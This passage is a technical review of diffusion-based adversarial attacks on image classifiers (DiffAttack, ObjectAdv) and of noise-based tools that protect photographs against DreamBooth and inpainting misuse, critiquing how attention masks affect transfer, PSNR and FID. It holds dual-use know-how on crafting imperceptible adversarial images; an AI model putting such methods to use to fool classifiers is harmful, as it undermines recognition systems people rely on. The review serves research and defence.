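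### A gain that needs no skill

Any mask raises PSNR, whether or not it is in a sensible place. Write E for the squared error averaged over the whole picture. Then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / E)

Suppose the noise is spread evenly, and a mask then keeps it on a fraction f of the pixels. The average falls from E to f·E, so PSNR rises by

10 · log₁₀(255² / (f·E)) − 10 · log₁₀(255² / E) = −10 · log₁₀(f)

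| Share of the picture that keeps its noise | Rise in PSNR |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.2 dB |
| 1/2 | 3.0 dB |
| 1/4 | 6.0 dB |
| 1/10 | 10.0 dB |

A mask over the sky raises the image-similarity score as much as a mask of equal size over the cat. LPIPS also averages over positions and should fall for much the same reason. A better score for a masked attack is therefore weak evidence that the mask was well placed.

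The formula still holds for uneven noise if f is the share of the squared error that remains after masking. Readers can then calculate from a published PSNR how much of the change a mask removed.

### DiffAttack

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an unrestricted attack called DiffAttack. It inverts the photograph only partway, then repeatedly adjusts the noisy latent to raise a surrogate classifier's error.

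In one example, the largest change to a pixel value was 84 per cent of the full range, compared with about 6 per cent for the ordinary pixel attacks shown beside it. The changes follow shapes and surfaces in the picture and look less like grain. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the denoising.

The program minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = α·L_attack + β·L_transfer + γ·L_structure

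L_attack is the negative of the classifier's error, so minimising it increases that error. L_structure is the squared difference between the self-attention maps of the altered latent and those of an untouched copy. Minimising it keeps the shapes in place, which fits the earlier finding that self-attention maps contain an animal's contour. L_transfer acts on the cross-attention maps and is meant to help the attack work on classifiers other than the surrogate.

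The quality of the picture also depends heavily on how far the inversion goes. Going further towards noise leaves more room for the attack but damages the picture more. Without the other safeguards, a stronger inversion gave an FID of 97.9 and a weaker one 66.7. Adding L_structure lowered this to 63.5, and reconstructing the photograph more accurately lowered it to 62.3. Chen and colleagues measured FID against ImageNet's validation photographs, against which the unaltered test photographs scored 57.8.

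### Flattening the map

The term for transfer is

L_transfer = Var(average cross-attention map of the object's name)

where Var is the variance over positions and the average runs over the denoising steps. A map that is bright on the cat and dark elsewhere has a high variance, and a perfectly flat map has a variance of zero. Chen and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion as a kind of recognition model. If the altered picture leaves the map for "cat" flat, the model no longer links the word to the animal, and they hoped that such a picture would also be more likely to fool classifiers that the program never used.

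The program can reduce L_transfer without hiding the cat's location. Suppose a map has only four positions, with weights 0.12, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Its variance is 0.0012. If the start token takes half of that weight at every position, the map becomes 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the variance falls by three quarters, to 0.0003. The cat's position still has three times the weight of each of the others.

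In practice the term had little effect. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other ten classifiers labelled 66.5 per cent of the altered pictures correctly without the term and 65.4 per cent with it. Giving Stable Diffusion the object's name as a prompt lowered their accuracy more, from 70.0 to 66.5 per cent.

The journal version of *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* breaks these averages down by classifier. The term lowered accuracy on seven of the ten classifiers, with the largest drop on VGG-19 (from 59.2 to 55.6 per cent). On the other three, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The term weakened the attack on the surrogate, Inception-v3, where accuracy rose from 10.9 to 13.9 per cent. It also slightly weakened the attack on four classifiers trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust, whose accuracy averaged 46.9 per cent without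 the term and 47.8 with it.

Most of the transfer came from using a diffusion model. When Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and perturbed the pixels directly, the ten unseen classifiers got 74.5 per cent right, compared with 66.5 per cent for DiffAttack without the flattening term. Flattening adds little to this, which isn't surprising because an image classifier has no cross-attention maps for words. A flat map in Stable Diffusion can affect the classifier only indirectly, through whatever changes in the picture made the map flat.

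Flattening could also interfere with masking, because the mask comes from the same map. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the program makes the mask once at the start or again after every change to the latent. If it remakes the mask each time, flattening would erase the information the mask depends on.

### DiffAttack with a mask

DiffAttack distorts some photographs badly, so Chen and colleagues tried to limit the distortion with what they call a "pseudo" mask. They make it from the cross-attention maps for the category name, using the usual steps. The mask has a soft version and a hard version, which is thresholded at half the maximum.

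The outlines must have been rough, because the test photographs were only 224 pixels wide. At that size, the grid with 32-pixel patches, which gave the best outlines in *FA-Seg*'s comparison of single grids, has 7 × 7 positions.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 pictures the classifiers labelled correctly. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Mask | Enlargement | Accuracy on the surrogate | Mean accuracy on ten other classifiers | FID |
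|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | 80.5 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| None | – | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 |
| Hard | Nearest neighbour | 17.8 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| Hard | Bilinear | 18.3 | 73.3 | 59.3 |
| Soft | Bilinear | 18.4 | 76.5 | 58.8 |

Without a mask, the attack lowered mean accuracy on the other ten classifiers by 24.0 points. With a mask, it lowered mean accuracy by 12.9 to 16.1 points, or 54 to 67 per cent of the unmasked effect. All ten classifiers got more pictures right when the attack was masked. These drops are measured from the paper's baseline of 89.4, which averages all eleven classifiers, including the surrogate. Leaving out the surrogate gives a baseline of 90.2 and raises the percentages by about one point.

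Masking weakened the attack far less on the surrogate. The unmasked attack lowered accuracy there by 66.6 points and the masked ones by about 62, so they kept at least 93 per cent of the effect. When the program has access to the classifier's internals, it can evidently find a change that works within almost any reasonable region. A change that also fools classifiers whose internals it can't access is harder to find, and the mask leaves fewer possible changes to search.

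Masking made the attacked pictures more ordinary, as measured by FID. The unmasked attack raised FID by 4.5 above that of the unaltered photographs, while the masked attacks raised it by 1.0 to 1.5. Masking therefore removed about three quarters of the added FID and kept over half of the attack's effect. Weakening the attack over the whole picture would also lower FID, so the fair comparison is with an unmasked attack weakened to the same level, which Chen and colleagues don't test. They did test a different attack, which changes the prompt's encoding and leaves the latent alone. It had an FID of 58.8, the same as the soft mask, and left the ten classifiers with an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. The soft mask was more effective at equal FID, though the prompt attack transferred poorly in general.

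The masks differed roughly as one would expect. The soft mask, which weakens the change on the dimmer parts of the object, gave the weakest attack and the lowest FID. The bilinear hard mask, which tends to be slightly larger, transferred a little better than the nearest-neighbour one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that transfer dropped because classifiers also use the background. A classifier that has mostly seen boats on water, for instance, may treat water as evidence of a boat, and a mask that protects the water leaves that evidence intact. This is plausible, and they cite earlier research on recognition with and without the object. But their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that an attack confined to a smaller area can change fewer pixels, whatever the area contains. A mask that misses part of the object would also reduce transfer. Separating these explanations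 would require masks of equal size on the object and on the background.

Chen and colleagues count the mask among their trials with limited success. For badly distorted photographs they prefer to weaken the inversion.

### ObjectAdv

Zhao and colleagues make the mask central to their attack. To create it, they use the photograph's true category as the prompt, take the cross-attention maps from the last part of the denoising and keep normalised values above 0.5. When the category name has two words, such as "monarch butterfly", they use the union of the two words' masks.

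ObjectAdv doesn't paste pixels. It combines latents:

z* ← M·z* + (1 − M)·z

where z* is the latent of the altered picture and z that of the clean one. The program does the same with the cross-attention and self-attention maps, so that outside the mask they come from the clean run. This resembles what Prompt-to-Prompt does to preserve a picture during editing, except that the copying stops at the edge of the object. The decoder still has to turn the combined latent into pixels, so the background is a reconstruction and can differ slightly from the photograph, unlike in DiffAttack's composite with a hard mask.

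The attack has two stages. In the early steps, the model denoises normally with the correct category in the prompt, which settles the layout and the object's shape. In the later steps, the prompt names a closely related category instead, and the program changes the latent inside the mask to make the classifier fail. This is meant to keep a bird's shape, for example, while making its details more like those of another kind of bird.

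Like DiffAttack, ObjectAdv has a term for the cross-attention maps, but it penalizes the correlation between the clean and altered maps. Correlation ignores scale, so the attack can't lower this term by shrinking all the weights equally, as it can with DiffAttack's variance term. Zhao and colleagues don't test the term separately, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

They do test the three main components, with ResNet-50 as both surrogate and target:

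| Mask | Change of prompt | Edge smoothing | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 99.7% | 42.27 |
| yes | yes | no | 99.4% | 30.46 |
| yes | yes | yes | 99.2% | 26.79 |
| yes | no | yes | 93.8% | 24.83 |

The mask lowers FID by almost 12 points and reduces the attack's success rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about three images in a thousand. That reduction seems remarkably small compared with the one in Chen and colleagues' trial, but the target here is the surrogate, where DiffAttack's masks also reduced success only slightly.

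### Does it matter where the mask is?

Zhao and colleagues also ran their attack with masks from other sources, again on ResNet-50 only.

| Source of the mask | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 99.5% | 39.56 |
| ObjectAdv's attention mask | 99.2% | 26.79 |
| Segment Anything | 96.2% | 30.44 |
| DiffAttack's attention mask | 90.3% | 29.98 |
| Random mask | 84.6% | 34.50 |

The random-mask row is the most informative because the mask uses no information about the object, yet the attack still succeeded on 84.6 per cent of pictures. Success against the surrogate is therefore a weak test of whether a mask covers the right region. The result doesn't show that the attack works from the background alone, because a random mask will usually cover part of the object by accident.

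The attack failed on 15.4 per cent of the pictures with random masks and on 0.8 per cent with ObjectAdv's own masks. Location may well explain this big difference, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how large any of the masks were or what shape the random ones had. If the random masks covered less of the picture, their size alone could have caused the extra failures. FID was higher with the random masks than with any other kind, which hints that they covered more of the picture. But FID could also have been higher because random patches left more visible edges, or because the program made stronger changes when the classifier was hard to fool.

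Segment Anything, a general segmentation model from Meta, did worse than ObjectAdv's mask on both measures, although its outlines would be expected to be more accurate than those of an attention map. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their mask finds a region closely related to the object. Attention may mark the parts that matter most for recognising the object. Another possible explanation is that the union over words gives the attack more room, although a larger mask alone would probably also raise FID. The rest of the method may also suit the mask it was designed with.

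The gap between the two attention masks is a reason for caution about all these explanations. DiffAttack's mask comes from the same kind of map as ObjectAdv's, with the same relative cut-off, yet it scored 9 points lower than ObjectAdv's and also lower than Segment Anything's. If details such as the choice of steps and the treatment of multi-word names can matter this much, comparing one attention mask with one segmentation mask doesn't establish that either source is better. A comparison using masks of equal area, and classifiers other than the surrogate, would be much more convincing.

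### Classifiers that the program never used

Zhao and colleagues measured how well the complete attacks transfer. They made adversarial images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested them on five other classifiers: VGG-19, MobileNet-v2, ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The paper's averages include ResNet-50, which hides part of the difference, so the last three columns below average only the five unseen classifiers.

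| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Unseen, all pictures | Unseen, PSNR above 22 | Unseen, FID below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 62.0% | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| DiffAttack with a mask | 92.1% | 36.7% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| ObjectAdv | 99.2% | 45.3% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| ObjectAdv, faster version | 100.0% | 50.5% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

Masking DiffAttack weakened it by 4 points on the surrogate and 25 points on the unseen classifiers. This result, from a different group using a different surrogate, matches the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

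The size of the loss is also similar to that in the original trial. The success rates for unmasked DiffAttack are almost exactly 100 minus the accuracies that Chen and colleagues reported, so they seem to include photographs that the classifiers get wrong without any attack. These five classifiers get about 8 per cent of the photographs wrong in this way. If Zhao and colleagues counted both attacks in the same way, subtracting these errors leaves 54 points for the unmasked attack and 29 for the masked one. The masked attack then kept 53 per cent of the effect, close to the 54 to 67 per cent in the original trial.

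ObjectAdv transfers better than masked DiffAttack but worse than unmasked DiffAttack. Zhao and colleagues compare ObjectAdv with and without its mask only on ResNet-50, so their claim that local attacks are the better choice rests on image quality and success against the surrogate. Masking may reduce ObjectAdv's transfer too, but they did not measure this.

They would answer that many of DiffAttack's pictures are too distorted to count. When they keep only pictures with a PSNR above 22, the order reverses, and ObjectAdv leads DiffAttack by 41 to 33 per cent. With the FID cut-off, the lead is 45 to 25. They conclude that the high transfer of earlier attacks comes mainly from unreasonable distortion. Even with these cut-offs, though, masked DiffAttack stays below the unmasked version in every column, so something other than the mask must account for much of ObjectAdv's lead over DiffAttack.

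The selection is also a problem because Zhao and colleagues seem to count rejected pictures as failures, so a selected score combines how many pictures pass with how well those pictures transfer. NCF, an attack that changes colours, had an average PSNR below 15, and its success on ResNet-50 dropped from 89.9 to 1.6 per cent with the PSNR cut-off. The pass rate and transfer can be roughly separated for DiffAttack. Its success on ResNet-50 fell from 96.3 to 54.2 per cent, so about 56 per cent of its pictures must have passed. If 33 per cent of all its pictures both passed and fooled an unseen classifier, then about 59 per cent of those that passed fooled it, slightly less than the 62 per cent before selection. On this reading, DiffAttack produces too many distorted pictures, but the ones that pass transfer about as well as the rest, which doesn't fit the idea that distortion is the main reason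 for its success.

The table behind this estimate has two oddities. The PSNR cut-off lowered ObjectAdv's success on ResNet-50 by only 0.7 points, so it can have rejected very few pictures, yet it lowered success on ViT-B by 6.7 points. That is hard to explain if both numbers come from the same set of pictures. Also, FID compares whole sets of images, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they applied the FID cut-off to single pictures. The reversal is probably real, in that ObjectAdv yields more pictures that are both close to the original and effective on other classifiers, but the exact margins are doubtful.

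### With defences in place

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences that clean up a picture before it is classified. HGD uses a network trained to remove adversarial noise, R&P resizes and pads the picture at random, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

| Attack | HGD | R&P | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 37.9% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| DiffAttack with a mask | 38.4% | 32.8% | 52.9% |
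| ObjectAdv | 50.3% | 50.5% | 60.5% |
| ObjectAdv, faster version | 53.8% | 54.2% | 65.1% |

ObjectAdv has the higher success rate throughout. The mask greatly reduces DiffAttack's success rate on undefended classifiers but makes little difference here. Zhao and colleagues don't name the surrogate for this test, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. They also don't list results for unaltered photographs. A defence that regenerates the picture can itself cause errors, so without that baseline one can't tell how many of the errors under DiffPure are due to the attack.

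Chen and colleagues give a rough baseline for unmasked DiffAttack. They found that DiffPure raised Inception-v3's accuracy on the attacked pictures by only 13.9 points, to about 28 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent on unaltered photographs. For five ordinary pixel attacks, the gain was 21.5 to 55.5 points. Their explanation is that DiffAttack's changes have already been through a diffusion model's denoising, so a second round removes less of them. If that is right, DiffAttack's advantage comes from how it makes its changes and would not depend on a mask.

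### Seams, blocks and what people notice

A mask can also introduce visible defects. In Chen and colleagues' example of a hot-air balloon with writing on its skin, the masked attacks preserved the writing better than the unmasked one, but the hard mask left blocky artefacts. Since the writing is on the object under attack, the masks must have left part of that object alone or weakened the change there. The soft mask produced fewer blocks, but the attack using it transferred least.

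Zhao and colleagues deal with the seam at the mask's edge during the attack. They widen the mask a little, compare the clean and altered self-attention maps in the widened region, and use a Fourier transform to keep only the broad differences. The attack then penalises differences in those places, which makes the altered object more like the original where the two don't join well. In their component test this lowered FID from 30.46 to 26.79, so a noticeable part of the remaining damage was probably at or near the edge.

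Adding a mask brought DiffAttack's pictures only slightly closer to the originals. For ResNet-50, it raised PSNR from 22.66 to 23.84 decibels, which by the formula above left about 76 per cent of the squared error. If the error had been spread evenly and the masks had covered half of each picture, PSNR would have risen by 3 decibels instead of 1.2. The masks may have been large, DiffAttack may already concentrate its changes on the object, or the attack may have made stronger changes inside the mask to compensate for the lost area. ObjectAdv reached 28.08 decibels, which means about 29 per cent of unmasked DiffAttack's squared error. Since a mask alone did so little for DiffAttack, most of that improvement probably comes from the rest of ObjectAdv's design.

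The FID scores that Zhao and colleagues list for the different attacks are less useful, because those for DiffAttack and ObjectAdv almost certainly use different reference images. The DiffAttack score, 62.6, is the same as in Chen and colleagues' paper, where unaltered photographs score 57.8. ObjectAdv scores 26.79, far below the unaltered photographs, and altering photographs could hardly make them so much more typical of ImageNet. Comparisons among ObjectAdv's own variants should not have this problem.

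None of these measures shows whether a person would notice the changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real and adversarial photographs for signs of modification. An attack passed if the average rating of its pictures was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. Three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, including DiffAttack, all failed this test. Chen and colleagues had used FID, LPIPS and example pictures to judge that DiffAttack's changes were hard to see. Fazlija and colleagues cite earlier evidence that automatic measures predict human perception poorly.

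This problem could be worse than usual for masks. PSNR compares the altered picture with the original, which a viewer normally doesn't have. Someone who sees only the altered picture may not notice that a wall is a slightly different shade, but can see a blocky edge around the cat. A mask that removes the change in the wall but adds the edge would improve PSNR and could still make the picture look more suspicious. Zhao and colleagues also relied on automatic measures and example pictures, so whether masking hides an attack from people remains an open question.

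## How do tools that protect photographs use the maps?

Tools that add protective noise to a photograph use cross-attention maps in two ways. Some use a map as a mask to decide where the noise goes, much as the attacks on classifiers do. Others use the noise to disrupt the map itself, so that a generator no longer connects the word "woman" with the woman in the picture. This noise usually covers the whole photograph, and the map appears only in the formula the program optimises. A mask only has to match the face, but a map targeted by the noise must also affect what the generator draws.

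### Keeping the noise on the face

*DDAP* protects photographs of people against DreamBooth, with "sks" as the rare token that stands for the person. It builds on an earlier protection, Anti-DreamBooth. DDAP alternates between training a surrogate DreamBooth model on the photographs for a few steps and changing the photographs to raise that model's training error. It also pushes each photograph's latent away from its clean version and puts part of the noise into fine detail by altering the high frequencies of small image blocks.

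The mask comes from the surrogate model, which the method trains anyway, so it requires little extra work. Once DreamBooth has trained the surrogate to associate "sks" with the person, that token has a cross-attention map like any other, and in the published examples the map is bright on the face. The program runs DDIM inversion on the photograph, collects the token's DAAM map, thresholds it to make the mask, and multiplies the adversarial noise by the mask.

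For the test, the program added noise with a budget of 12/255 to portraits from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. DreamBooth then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected portraits, and the fine-tuned model generated new pictures from the prompt "a photo of sks person".

| | Without the mask | With the mask | Better for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR of the protected photograph | 30.10 | 31.93 | higher |
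| LPIPS of the protected photograph | 0.29 | 0.25 | lower |
| Generated pictures with no detectable face | 83% | 90% | higher |
| Identity similarity of the detected faces | 0.23 | 0.23 | lower |
| Quality of the generated faces (SER-FIQ) | 0.12 | 0.15 | lower |

PSNR rose by 1.83 decibels. The formula from the previous section gives the same increase for any mask that keeps about two thirds of evenly spread noise, wherever the mask lies, so the increase does not show that the mask was well placed. Protection did not fall even though the mask removed a third of the squared error, which is a more useful finding.

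DiffAttack, by contrast, lost a third or more of its effect on unseen classifiers when Chen and colleagues masked it. One likely reason for the difference is that the background of a portrait contains little information about the face, so noise there mostly had no effect. Another is that the surrogate and the target were both DreamBooth models based on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Masking also weakened the classifier attacks very little on their own surrogates.

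The rise from 83 to 90 per cent is weaker evidence that masking improves protection. Each result is a single average with no measure of variation between runs, and the quality of the generated faces changed slightly in the direction of weaker protection. The identity score covers only pictures in which the detector found a face, which were 17 per cent of the pictures without masking and 10 per cent with it. The comparison shows that about a third of the noise was unnecessary. It did not include a mask of the same size in a different place, so it does not show that using attention to place the mask removed the right third.

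The mask accounts for about half of DDAP's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth on these portraits. Anti-DreamBooth left 76 per cent of the generated pictures without a detectable face, at a PSNR of 28.77 decibels, and DDAP did better on both measures even without its mask. On CelebA-HQ, which has sharper portraits, the complete method left 75 per cent without a detectable face, only slightly more than Anti-DreamBooth's 73 per cent, though its PSNR was still 2 decibels higher.

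### When the misuser picks another token or model

The owner of a photograph has to guess which token and which version of Stable Diffusion someone misusing it will choose. *DDAP* includes tests in which the guess is wrong.

| Noise computed for | Misuser's DreamBooth | No detectable face | Identity similarity | Face quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sks", version 2.1 | "sks", version 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
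| "sks", version 2.1 | "t@t", version 2.1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| "sks", version 2.1 | "sks", version 1.5 | 99.75 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "sks", version 1.5 | "sks", version 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

With a different token, DreamBooth produced a detectable face in 29 per cent of the pictures, up from 10 per cent, and the quality score of those faces more than tripled, but they still did not look much like the person. For comparison, *Anti-Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an identity similarity of 0.66 on the same collection when the photographs were unprotected.

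The value 99.75 appears in a column of fractions, so it is presumably a percentage and should read 0.9975. If so, noise computed on version 2.1 disrupted version 1.5 more than it disrupted version 2.1. This is unusual for transfer, but Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with their protection, where the share of images without a detectable face rose from 62 to 89 per cent. Version 1.5 may be easier to disrupt.

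These tests cover the complete method, not the mask alone. The mask is unlikely to be the weak point, because the face stays in the same place whichever token or model the misuser chooses.

### Noise that the misuser erases

A mask that confines the noise to the face can be the wrong choice against inpainting, in which someone marks a region of a photograph and has a model fill it with new content. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AdvPaint*, point out that the inpainting model receives the photograph with the marked region blanked out, which removes any noise there. If someone replaces a person and keeps the background, the noise on the face is lost and only noise in the background can interfere.

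AdvPaint therefore protects both parts of the picture. A segmentation system finds the object, and the program draws a box around it, then enlarges the box to 1.2 times its width and height. It computes one noise pattern for the inside of the box and another for the outside. The table compares this with using a single pattern for the whole photograph. The scores are FID between the original and inpainted photographs, and higher is better for the owner.

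| Misuser replaces | Shape of the marked region | One pattern | Two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| the object | exact outline | 345.76 | 347.88 |
| the object | box | 271.73 | 289.63 |
| the background | everything outside the outline | 191.15 | 219.07 |
| the background | everything outside the box | 266.00 | 303.90 |

Separate patterns help most when the misuser replaces the background, leaving only the noise on the object. A single pattern probably relies partly on the noise that this edit erases. The protection also holds when the marked region doesn't match the box. When Jeon and colleagues shifted the region beyond the edge of the box, FID hardly changed for replaced objects (293 against 295) and was higher for replaced backgrounds (258 against 225).

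### What noise in a photograph can reach

In a cross-attention layer, the photograph supplies only the queries, and the prompt supplies the keys and values. If somebody edits the photograph with an unchanged model, noise in it can therefore change the attention weights but not the values. In self-attention, the noise can change the queries, keys and values.

AdvPaint's calculation follows this division. For cross-attention, the program maximises

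Σ ‖Q(x + δ) − Q(x)‖²

where x is the photograph, δ the noise, Q the queries, and the sum runs over the layers. For self-attention, it adds the same expression for the queries, the keys and the values.

A query can change a lot without changing the map. On the 16 × 16 grid of Stable Diffusion 1, each query has 160 numbers and there are 77 keys, so a query can move in at least 83 independent directions without changing any token's score. The program may use part of the noise budget on such changes, although that noise can still contribute to the self-attention terms.

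Jeon and colleagues compared this target with older ones on the same inpainting model and with the same noise budget, using 100 photographs and 50 prompts. The table gives FID for regions that follow the object's exact outline.

| Aim of the noise | Object replaced | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Move the latent towards a chosen target | 211.35 | 128.01 |
| Raise the error in predicting noise | 224.81 | 116.60 |
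| Lower the error in predicting noise | 182.12 | 97.44 |
| Change the attention inputs (AdvPaint) | 347.88 | 219.07 |

AdvPaint leads by a wide margin. Even with a single noise pattern it scored 345.76 and 191.15, so most of the lead comes from the target rather than from dividing the picture. The comparison has no row for unprotected photographs. Replacing a dog with an orange moves a picture away from the original even without protection, so the scores rank the methods but don't show how much each improves on no protection. AdvPaint also uses its cross-attention and self-attention terms together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

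The example maps show two kinds of failure. With the prompt "a pineapple", the word's attention moved to the unmarked part of the photograph, and no pineapple appeared. With "a bear at a waterfall", the model ignored the bear in the photograph and drew a second one in the new background. The second picture is still a coherent fake, although it is not what the misuser wanted.

### Interfering with what personalisation learns

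Personalisation retrains the model on the photographs, so noise in them can influence the cross-attention keys and values. *Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) bases a protection called CAAT on this. The paper starts from Custom Diffusion, a personalisation method that retrains little more than the matrices producing these keys and values. The matrices are a small part of the model, but they change a lot during personalisation.

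CAAT's loss function has no term for the map. At each step, the program computes the ordinary error in predicting noise, adjusts the key and value matrices to lower it, and adjusts the photograph to raise it. Both adjustments use the same gradient calculation. CAAT took about 2.5 minutes to protect a set of photographs on a consumer graphics card. Anti-DreamBooth took 5.5 minutes, and Mist, which combines the error in predicting noise with a target for the latent, took 5.

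The main comparison used four photographs of each of ten people from CelebA-HQ and gave the protections different noise budgets. A separate test of CAAT at half its usual budget allows a fairer comparison. The scores are FID between generated and clean pictures, and higher scores are better for the photographs' owner.

| Protection | Noise budget | Custom Diffusion | DreamBooth | SVDiff | Textual Inversion |
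|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 195 | 179 | 218 | 242 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.05 | 207 | 307 | 308 | 378 |
| CAAT | 0.05 | 225 | 251 | 307 | 302 |
| CAAT | 0.10 | 250 | 371 | 355 | 396 |
| Mist | 0.125 | 233 | 275 | 317 | 348 |

With a budget of 0.10, CAAT has the highest FID in every column. With 0.05, it beats Anti-DreamBooth only on Custom Diffusion and does clearly worse on DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. Custom Diffusion retrains the same matrices that CAAT works on, so CAAT's advantage there fits the idea behind it, but the claim of general superiority seems to depend on the larger budget. However, the two programs may measure the budget on different scales, since Xu and colleagues describe the visible noise of CAAT at 0.10 as similar to that of Anti-DreamBooth.

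A protection called CoPSAM adds a term for the map. Xu, Butt and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Protection in Personalized Diffusion Models via Targeted Cross-Attention Adversarial Attack*, consider prompts such as "a photo of a ktn man", where "ktn" is the personal token. During personalisation, the map of "ktn" comes to mark the man's face. CoPSAM tries to make this map differ from the map of "man", so that the new token learns neither the man's features nor what a man looks like in general. It combines two quantities:

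L = (1 − λ) · L_rec + λ · cos(A_v, A_o)

L_rec is the error in predicting noise, A_v is the map of the personal token, and A_o is the map of the class word. The cosine is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. Scaling a whole map up or down doesn't change the cosine, so the program has to change the map's pattern to affect it. The best results came with λ = 0.1.

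According to the description, the noise should lower the cosine, but the printed algorithm moves the photograph in the direction that raises all of L, which would make the maps more alike. This is probably a misprint.

All protections in the CoPSAM comparison had a budget of 8/255. The test covered eight people.

| Protection | Identity similarity | No detectable face | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.06% | 66.5 |
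| Mist | 0.64 | 0.06% | 74.8 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.62 | 0.12% | 87.0 |
| CAAT | 0.60 | 0.18% | 96.1 |
| CoPSAM | 0.50 | 0.37% | 126.7 |

The percentages correspond to 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6 pictures out of 1,600, which would be 200 for each person. The generator therefore almost always drew a proper face, and the protection lies in making that face look less like the person. Doubling CoPSAM's perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered the similarity to 0.36.

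CAAT is the most useful comparison in the table because it is nearly the same as CoPSAM without the map term. Both train only cross-attention layers, for 250 steps at the same learning rate. The fall in similarity from 0.60 to 0.50 is therefore a rough estimate of the map term's effect, though with eight people it could easily be inaccurate.

These numbers also give context for DDAP's 90 per cent. CoPSAM's tests used Custom Diffusion, and in the CAAT comparison, too, pictures from Custom Diffusion nearly always contained a detectable face, whichever protection the photographs had. A protection's success can depend more on how the misuser personalises the model than on how the owner places the noise.

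### Pulling the map towards zero

Zheng and colleagues wanted one protection against both personalisation and direct editing. Their program repeats three stages. It first learns a text encoding that describes the photograph, starting from an empty prompt, then updates the noise, and finally trains the U-Net on the noisy photograph, as a misuser would. The noise has to raise the error in predicting noise and also lower

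‖M_target − M‖²

where M is the cross-attention map and M_target is a grid of zeros.

If M includes every token, the program can't make all the weights zero, because the weights at each position sum to 1. The closest it can get is a weight of 1/77 for each token. Each position would then draw equally on every token, so the text would have the same influence everywhere. DiffAttack's flattening term instead evens out one word's map over the positions.

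The learned text encoding turns out to matter a great deal. The table shows results for DreamBooth on VGGFace2.

| Learned text encoding | Map term | No detectable face | Identity similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50% | 0.22 | 432 |
| no | yes | 53% | 0.22 | 433 |
| yes | no | 52% | 0.19 | 441 |
| yes | yes | 62% | 0.15 | 457 |

The map term adds almost nothing with the fixed prompt "a photo of a person", but with a learned encoding it raises the share of images without a detectable face by 10 percentage points and lowers identity similarity from 0.19 to 0.15. A plausible explanation is that a generic prompt's maps have little to do with how the model represents a particular photograph, so disturbing them does little damage. Disturbing the learned encoding's maps would do more because that encoding fits the photograph better.

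The exact target seems to matter less. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the zeros with random values or a diagonal line of ones, 58 and 59 per cent of the pictures, respectively, had no detectable face, still more than the 52 per cent without a map term. But FID was lower with both targets than with no map term, so they didn't help on every measure.

Anti-Diffusion's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth also depends on which personalisation method the attacker uses. For DreamBooth on VGGFace2, identity similarity was 0.15 with Anti-Diffusion and 0.24 with Anti-DreamBooth. For LoRA, a lighter method that trains small additions to the model's weights, the values were 0.35 and 0.37. The share of generated images without a detectable face was 21 per cent for both tools under LoRA.

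The editing test used 50 picture-prompt pairs and two editing methods, MasaCtrl and DiffEdit. The CLIP score measures how well the edited picture matches the requested text. Anti-Diffusion lowered it from 27.4 to 26.4 for MasaCtrl and from 27.7 to 25.3 for DiffEdit, more than any other protection in the comparison. The score can fall only a limited amount even when editing fails completely, because an unchanged photograph of a standing dog still partly matches a request for a jumping dog.

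### Sending the attention elsewhere

A program can also try to direct the edit to the wrong part of the picture, rather than only weakening a word's map. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called DANP, which lowers the edit prompt's attention where the prompt belongs and raises it everywhere else. DANP needs a mask only to divide the map into these two parts, and the noise it adds covers the whole photograph.

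An earlier protection, Semantic Attack, also lowers attention and finds the relevant region with a fixed cut-off of 0.02. In an example with the word "sunset", this marked only a small part of the sunset, which is the usual weakness of fixed cut-offs. DANP rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and picks the cut-off with Kapur's method. Like Otsu's method, it tries every possible cut-off, but it keeps the one that gives the two groups the largest total entropy, which is high when values spread evenly over many levels:

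τ* = the τ that maximises H₀(τ) + H₁(τ)

where H₀ is the entropy of the values up to the cut-off and H₁ that of the values above it.

The program then minimises

‖A · M‖² − λ · ‖A · (1 − M)‖²

where A is the map, M the mask and λ = 1. The first term shrinks as attention leaves the relevant region, and the second rewards attention outside it. A further term pushes the U-Net's noise prediction for the protected photograph away from its prediction for the original.

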